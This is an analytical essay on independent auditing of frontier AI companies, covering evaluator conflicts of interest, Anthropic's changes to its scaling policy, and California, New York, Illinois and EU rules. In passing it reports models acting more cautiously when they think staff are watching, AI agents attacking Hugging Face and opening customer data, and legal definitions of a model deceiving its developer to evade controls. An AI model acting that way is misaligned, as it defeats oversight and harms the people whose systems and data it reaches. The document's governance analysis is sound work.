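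An auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason not to upset the client. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, though it accepts free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar standard, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

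Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to judge by that standard. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client. But it also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial ties, and they call for work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

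An audit with a narrow scope can be accurate and still mislead. Desai warns that if the main danger lies outside the scope, customers may take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, gives an example from another field. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but it appears to cover too little to have changed employers' behaviour much. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own criteria and widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

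Anthropic quickly changed its terms for publishing outside reviews. METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. Still, a single published review gives readers little assurance if the company could have suppressed it, because they would not know about reviews it did suppress. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that under the newer arrangement, six METR evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and can publish without a company veto.

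Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, set out the limits that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed on the company's right to redact audit reports. The company may remove material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, objected to the company reserving any such right. That seems too strict, since a report that explained how to steal a model would do harm. But a passage can be both proprietary and unfavourable, and the company decides which label to use. A third party who could read the passage and settle the dispute would make the rule more credible.

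A firm that designed a control should not certify it. In AI, the same problem extends to the frameworks. METR proposed the original idea for them, so if it judged whether a framework was adequate, it would partly be judging its own work. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so it would be a poor choice to review it. Both organizations could still contribute usefully, but a second reviewer who had no part in the design should examine the same questions.

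#### Personal ties and life inside the company

Personal and professional ties, as well as money, can bias evaluators in a small field. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One lead investigator of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR responded that he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

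Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction. This would reduce conflicts of interest but also keep away some of the few people who understand how companies build frontier models. A workable compromise might let former employees join an auditor immediately but bar them for a time from auditing their old employer.

Embedded evaluators have a desk and colleagues at the company they assess, which raises a related worry. Lilian Edwards, a technology law scholar, told Krywko that the arrangement was a recipe for "cultural capture". Chiodo shares the worry but argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless without anyone to explain them. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce the risk from friendships, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the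 company works.

Models may also behave differently depending on who is evaluating them. In August 2026 the research group Transluce reported that frontier models were, on average, slightly more cautious when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee. Even so, an evaluator with an employee's account should repeat important tests from an ordinary customer's account.

### Too few experts and too many secrets

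Companies have practical reasons to hesitate. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. As a rough guide to the labour involved, the METR assessment took two and a half people 11 weeks, or a little over half a person-year, to cover one question at one company. Ten questions of that size at each of the accord's six signatories would take more than 30 people working for a year. That is a modest number beside the planned investments, but those people need to know enough to challenge the staff who train the models, and the companies want to hire the same people.

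Reviewers also create a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR has had two near-misses. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security.

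Other industries protect secrets during outside reviews by recording every file a reviewer opens, splitting sensitive material among several people and keeping the most secret documents in a supervised room. These measures slow the review, but they weaken a company's case for refusing all access. They don't remove the risk of a leak, and evaluators who hold several developers' secrets will become more attractive targets.

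Cotra (2026) raises a more basic difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. On this view, good standards require that the evidence first be shared widely. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on confidential access, because some of the evidence should stay secret and the rest takes expertise to interpret.

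Disagreement among experts about AI risk matters less for checking whether a company kept its commitments than for judging whether those commitments are adequate. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to establish that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, so compliance audits can start now. A certificate of adequacy would suggest more agreement among experts than there is. A published argument for adequacy that other researchers can challenge is probably more useful.

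### Proposals for a standards body

Two kinds of institution could make outside checks more uniform. The first would test models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry supervises brokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that by mid-September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. Elon Musk suggested instead that American and Chinese companies test each other's models. Rival companies have the expertise to do this, but they also have the most to gain from seeing each other's secrets.

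The second kind of institution would check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a scheme to accredit them, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Only this second kind would address Desai's complaint that assessors are unqualified or have conflicts of interest. A body that tests models could leave that problem unsolved, and could add another conflict of interest if the developers funded and ran it.

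Some commercial certification already exists. Desai describes a new joint product from an accountants' institute and an AI insurance company that combines a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. It could help a business choose a supplier, but it doesn't establish whether a frontier developer has followed its safety framework.

These bodies would need further powers to make a company act on bad results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. They also need agreed measurements, a way to report failed checks to the right people, and a requirement that the company fix the problems they find.

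The White House has so far preferred to let the industry work this out. An official told Curi in September that the leading companies needed to agree among themselves on what they wanted. Jay Clayton, who chairs the administration's AI task force, may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation. The accord's signatories have until 31 December to hire an auditor, but they have no common definition of a qualified one. Each contract will in effect set its own standard, so the companies should publish at least the clauses on scope, payment and redaction.

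## When companies revise, weaken or miss their commitments

An auditor compares a company's conduct with the safety framework in force at the time, but the company can rewrite the framework. Sometimes it has to, because the technology changes. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, people mostly used language models through chat windows. By early 2026, the models browsed the web, ran code and used computers. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* compares such commitments to the early years of aviation, when airlines tried out safety practices that later became the basis for regulation. Such trials are only useful if companies can drop the practices that fail.

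The freedom to revise commitments also makes it easy for a company to delete one before breaking it, which leaves no breach to explain. In 2018, after protests by its staff, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford acknowledged that the change might have been justified, but noted that a company can withdraw a promise whenever it wants with few immediate repercussions.

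### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the best-documented history of any framework. Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still in force on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

The early versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, which Anthropic first applied in May 2025, is meant to prevent theft by attackers without state backing and to stop models from helping people with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic never fully defined Levels 4 and 5, but people generally took them to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers.

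The table shows the main changes. Its sources are version 1.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2023), the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the comparison in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund.

| Version | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Test for dangerous abilities at least every three months | At least every six months | The shorter interval led to rushed tests |
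| 2.0, October 2024 | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe | May loosen safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent ones | None in the changelog |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the tests for Level 4 before training a Level 3 model | Review all thresholds whenever stronger safeguards take effect | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
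| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised | It need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider whom a state has compromised | Few employees could steal the weights, and misuse is likelier to come through the public product |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Do not train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | No such promise; publish safety goals and risk reports | Stopping alone while rivals continue could make the world less safe |
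| 3.0, February 2026 | Protect weights against state-backed thieves at higher levels of ability | A recommendation to the whole industry | One company may be unable to do it alone |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance | Show them to at least 200 employees | Some material is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |

Some revisions tightened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Since July Anthropic has had to disclose, at least in general terms, each redaction in a public report.

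The obvious objection to the 2025 changes is their timing. Anthropic dropped the promise to define Level 4 tests about two months before it first applied Level 3, and narrowed the Level 3 security standard in the same month that it applied that standard. Anthropic recorded both changes, with reasons, in its changelog, but a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that May, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of acting secretly.

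The charge fits the wider exception for competitors better. According to Williams and Freund, the exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, but it appeared in a footnote, and Anthropic left it out of the changelog's list of notable changes. Many readers still believed that the promise to pause was unconditional.

### The promise to pause

In version 1.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it said it would not relax a safety level on the grounds that competitors' models were just as dangerous, because the fact that those models pose a risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Anthropic's *Responsible Capability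 Scaling*, written in response to the British government, called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory trial finished, more powerful models were available.
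- **Politics.** The company had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments to act. Instead, they had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Cost.** Level 3 had proved affordable, but the higher levels might be impossible without help from other companies and governments.

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

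Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. If declaring a threshold crossed means stopping work, Karnofsky argued, the people who assess a model are under enormous pressure to find that the model has not crossed it. Karnofsky had felt this pressure but did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

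On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but acknowledged that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Reaching the threshold would have required the company to write a full argument that it had reduced the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

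### What replaced it

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, model behaviour and policy. The company calls these public goals rather than hard commitments and grades its own progress. By 2 April it had reported meeting two of the goals by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how long it keeps data. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, but Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for each project.

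The other main addition is a regular risk report, in which Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks and list any safeguards it has changed since the last report. If it goes ahead despite a high risk partly because competitors pose similar risks, it must defend that argument publicly. Williams and Freund thought the reports would reveal more than the old policy did, especially about models that only staff use. But they complained that Anthropic was still assessing itself, and suggested that it could at least have promised minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap.

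Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both concern models capable enough to cross its threshold for automated research.

1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
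2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument. It will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Neither promise applies if one competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, which is when keeping a promise to stop would hurt the company most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to it.

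Anthropic might have had to act on its old promise within the year. Version 3.0 kept the definition that Anthropic had used for its highest research threshold, and on 10 November 2026 the company declared the current threshold met. In February Karnofsky had written that the old policy would require protection against state-backed thieves at that point, and that there was no plausible way to provide it in time without a pause or a comparable slowdown. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic has reworded the threshold since February and based its declaration on progress it expected rather than on a model it had. Still, the old policy would probably have required it to prepare for a pause or use its exception for competitors. Under the new policy, outsiders can ask which of the two situations above applies, if either does.

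### Clauses that depend on rivals

METR recommended an exception for competitors in its first proposal for the frameworks, which Karnofsky quotes. To use it, a company would first have to try every other way of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a more detailed exception. OpenAI may lower its requirements for a type of risk only if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a system with that high risk without comparable safeguards, and if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

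The public acknowledgement makes OpenAI's clause much easier to check than most. But like other clauses that depend on what competitors do, it could lower the standard that developers share, and one careless developer would be enough to start the decline. The condition about overall danger is meant to prevent this, but the company that wants to lower its safeguards decides whether it has met the condition.

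Other companies left themselves more room to depart from their commitments. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Its April 2026 clause on weight security allows similar discretion and doesn't require the company to announce when it uses the clause. In 2025 Meta promised security for its most dangerous models only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", an exception that doesn't depend on what competitors do.

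As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them. Under its current policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that costs about the same, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. The change shifts the burden of proof from Anthropic, when it wants to do less, to anyone who thinks it should do more.

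### Was the promise worth keeping?

Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks Anthropic would have stopped. Karnofsky doesn't believe such a policy would make any leading company pause for long on its own. Williams and Freund thought a pause was unlikely even before the rewrite. They disagree with the critics about what follows from this.

Karnofsky concludes that the promise did little good and some harm. In Karnofsky's view, some competitors not far behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Governments would not treat it as a warning, because the evidence is so ambiguous that the pause would look like a false alarm. Karnofsky prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and compares this to a runner doing better by chasing a personal best than a world record.

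Critics replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong drew the opposite lesson. One recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had called the policy binding, and argued that if the company can change a promise at any time, it has not promised anything. Another said the change broke a promise that people had relied on when they chose their careers. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise, but asked who specifically had promised what to whom.

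The record shows that the policy did constrain Anthropic, contrary to the strongest version of the critics' claim. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have built such robust filters against weapons requests without it. Many teams had to cooperate, and the written rule gave them a shared target that management backed. But the record also supports a weaker version of the claim. The rule worked while following it was manageable, and Anthropic removed the harder parts before they took effect.

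Whether a pause would have achieved anything depends on how others would have reacted, and nobody has tried one. Wildeford describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company cuts corners although all would be better off if none did. That is an argument for regulation that binds them all, and Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave the matter to companies. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have helped bring about such regulation. They still came to view the rewrite fairly positively, after a negative first reaction, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also warned that other companies might weaken their promises without adding anything in return. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the rewrite mainly as a question of trust.

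The dispute reached a wider audience on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The early signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

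*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers made three charges against Anthropic: that it warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its promises to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. In the statement, the signatories accuse the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained on the day it took effect.

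Anthropic's published defence of dropping the pause, given in February, is that stopping alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead. That defence depends on the company working hard for rules that bind everyone, so the charge about lobbying is potentially the most damaging. Williams and Freund thought the company had done less to secure such rules than its own argument called for. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from the company was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. In the company's favour, its roadmap includes a goal to publish concrete proposals for rules that become stricter as the risks grow.

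### Missed deadlines and late reports

Anthropic has also published a list of its own lapses. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It explained that the delay gave staff time to bring out the model's abilities more fully.
- It replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy named in the policy without updating the policy. It considered the rule ambiguous and the new tests better.
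- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- It had not designed the tests in one area to establish the promised sixfold buffer, and relied on rough predictions instead.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. Missing a deadline by three days probably did no harm, and outsiders might never have learned of it if the company had not disclosed it. Anthropic responded partly by tracking compliance better and partly by relaxing its rules, including doubling the interval it had just exceeded. The looser rules may well have produced better tests, but a company that loosens a rule after every lapse will eventually comply fully without having to improve its practices.

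The missed Seoul deadline is easier to verify. Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit in February 2025, listed new frameworks from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and G42, so the deadline evidently prompted some companies to publish. But six signatories still had no framework at all that December, ten months after the deadline, and METR recorded no explanation from them.

System cards have come late too. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its name for a short system card, about three weeks later. Google explained that the March release was experimental. The White House and Seoul lists set no deadline for reports on new models, so critics could complain that people were using the model before they could read about its safety, but not that Google had missed a deadline.

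A 2026 case is harder to classify. Anthropic says in its policy that it intends its risk reports to be "direct, candid, and informative". The August report arguably falls short of that, since METR found its account of the research speed-up less informative than it could have been. But Anthropic stated only an intention, so a compliance reviewer could not easily call this a breach.

### Rules for changing a framework

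Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record how it differs from the previous one. These are good rules, but all the changes described above were made under them or similar ones. Five additions or refinements would make revisions easier to check.

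Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and publishes marked-up copies that show what it changed, but this history is incomplete. In mid-2026, its page had a marked-up copy for each revision since February, but not for version 3.0, the biggest change. A full rewrite is hard to mark up, so a table showing what became of each old promise would be more useful. METR keeps its own archive of the policy, which protects readers if a company edits or removes a page.

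Anthropic may publish a change to its commitments on the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to object before it applies. A company could give 30 days' notice before loosening a rule and still tighten rules immediately.

Some laws now require companies to publish and explain important changes. A useful explanation would also address the timing by disclosing whether any current or expected model is close to triggering the old rule. Karnofsky's February post did this when it revealed that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. The company's official announcement did not mention this.

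Changes that weaken a safeguard could require approval from someone with less to gain than the directors, who have to consider what a pause would cost the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust currently has only a right to be consulted on changes. A veto over those that weaken a safeguard would give it real power, but the company would need to define "weaken" carefully to prevent disputes over every edit.

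**A company would not loosen its policy while assessing a model.** It would finish the assessment under the version in force when it began, and apply any new version to the next model. This could leave it bound by a faulty test, but version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy handled that problem sensibly. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training. If it then found the test too cautious, it could write a better one, but it had to update the policy, with the board's approval, before resuming training. Revising the test therefore delayed training, so the company had little reason to do it unless the test was wrong.

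## How laws make a company's own framework enforceable

In 2025, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. Since 1 January 2026, a large developer that does so in California has also risked a fine. The state requires each large developer to write and publish a framework, and it penalises developers that break their frameworks or mislead people about them. Scholars of regulation call this arrangement, in which the state enforces rules that companies write for themselves, enforced self-regulation.

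Suppose a company promises in its framework to test for biological dangers before every release, then skips a test. The state's lawyers need to prove only that the company made the promise and didn't run the test. They don't need to show that the model was dangerous or persuade a judge that such tests are worthwhile. They can't bring this kind of case if the company never promised the test.

The technique suits a field in which companies know much more than officials. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), prepared for the state's governor, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which legislators largely followed. They could also build on the frameworks that most leading developers had already published after the Seoul summit.

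### What SB 53 requires

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

| Duty | Who owes it | When |
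|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Always, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish any material change, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | By the day of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
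| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Always |

The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. national and international standards and industry best practice
2. thresholds for dangerous abilities
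3. safeguards
4. reviews before a release or extensive internal use
5. assessments by third parties
6. security for unreleased model weights
7. responses to incidents
8. internal governance
9. risks from the company's own use of its models
10. updates to the framework

All ten concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised.

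The verb "describe" gives the company wide discretion. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". For example, a company has to explain how it uses outside assessors, but it could apparently say that it uses none.

The deadline for model reports clearly improves on the voluntary lists, which had no deadline. A large developer that published its report three weeks after release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be late.

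The rule on changes lets a company loosen its framework on 1 March and wait until the end of the month to tell anyone. By then, it may have released a model under the new wording. Anthropic's own policy is stricter, since it requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

#### Incidents that don't count

Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model, the developer would not have to report it as long as nobody had yet been hurt.

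In the best-known incident of 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, over roughly two and a half days in July, according to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets. If nobody was injured and the damage stayed far below $1 billion, the attack was reportable only under the law's remaining category. Lawyers could argue about whether the attack met each of that category's conditions: the model must deceive its developer to get round controls, do so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and do so in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

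The public learns little about the incidents that companies report. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized annual summary.

#### False statements, employees and fines

A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework, though a statement made reasonably and in good faith does not break this rule. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years, which an investigator could later demand.

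SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who is covered. An engineer who noticed an undeclared training run might not be covered and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

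Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's fines, which depend on severity and go up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a start-up that trained a frontier model on investors' money would have to report incidents but would face no fine under this law for failing to do so.

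### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, made the first detailed public accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in a risk tier, from one to three, for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

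OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it describes the newer document as explaining how its practices fit legal requirements. But the older framework has no category for loss of control, so those assessments can't fully replace the missing ones. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but the law still requires the report on each model to include a summary of the results.

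If the Attorney General agreed with the Midas Project, the size of the fine would depend on how a court counted violations, which the statute doesn't specify. Counting one violation for each of the three releases would give a maximum of $3 million. Counting the four missing tiers in each release separately would give twelve violations and a maximum of $12 million.

This accusation was unusually easy to investigate because The Midas Project needed only OpenAI's framework and three system cards. If OpenAI had promised to assess risks "as appropriate", there would have been nothing specific to check, and lawyers at other companies have probably noticed that vague commitments are harder to challenge.

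### What Carnegie thinks is missing

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November with Scott Singer as lead author, is the most thorough guide to carrying out SB 53. It presents the law mainly as a way to produce evidence. A government may lock in a bad policy if it acts too early, or leave people unprotected if it waits. Requiring companies to publish what they do, and letting officials check it, should improve later laws.

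More than a year after the governor signed the law, the state still had basic choices to make. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it had to decide which companies the policies should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters most for enforcement. If officials accept a framework that devotes one vague sentence to each of the ten subjects, the duty to comply with it will mean very little.

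The report identifies three areas that need more work:

- **Evaluation.** California needs more people and organisations able to test companies' claims. SB 53 doesn't require a company to hire any of them.
- **Incidents.** The state has to make sure that it receives enough information about serious ones. The narrow definition above is an obvious place to start.
- **Self-improving AI.** The law will have to deal with AI that automates AI research. The report came out on 10 November, the day Anthropic declared its own threshold for accelerated research met.

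The report discloses that some of the people involved have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works at Anthropic, another at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied much of SB 53, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws by their shared focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. The amended act "closely tracks" California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

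| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforced by | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |

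New York's original version was much harsher, with maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The March amendment reduced those fines and adopted California's revenue test for large developers. New York also added an office, not yet named when Davis Polk described it, that will administer the law and enforce parts of it. A specialist office could build the expertise to notice a poor framework, while an attorney general's staff also have to handle unrelated cases, such as those involving landlords or opioids.

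Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois law goes significantly further than the other two by requiring an independent third party to check each large developer's compliance every year. But according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), the auditor compares a company with the company's own standards. This is a compliance review in the terms used earlier, and a company with an undemanding framework should find it easy to pass.

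The Illinois law does not require audits until January 2028. If the companies that signed the White House accord meet their December deadlines, they will have had an auditor for about a year by then. The law's main effect may be to stop them from dropping the practice.

A developer is unlikely to write three frameworks or sell a different model in each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) therefore calls the three laws a de facto national standard. The strictest state will tend to set the standard on each point, so Californians will probably learn something from an audit done under Illinois law.

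### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and secure their models, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties broadly. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

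Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show it some other way. This gives companies a practical reason to sign that they didn't have with the White House and Seoul lists.

Security for model weights is a good example of how the code works, because it began as a promise to "invest":

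1. The Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.
2. Under the code, the company sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. The goal has to include at least insiders and outsiders without state backing.
3. The company writes the goal and its planned protections into a framework and gives this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of adopting it.
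4. Before releasing a model, it normally sends the AI Office a report that covers, among other things, the protections in place for that model.
5. If someone steals the weights, the company sends a first report within five days of finding out.

The fifth step differs from California law, under which the same theft may never have to be reported. Under the European wording, a serious cybersecurity breach that a model causes also counts, even without any injury.

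*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that governments broadly agree on what such rules should contain but disagree on definitions and scope. For example, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue.

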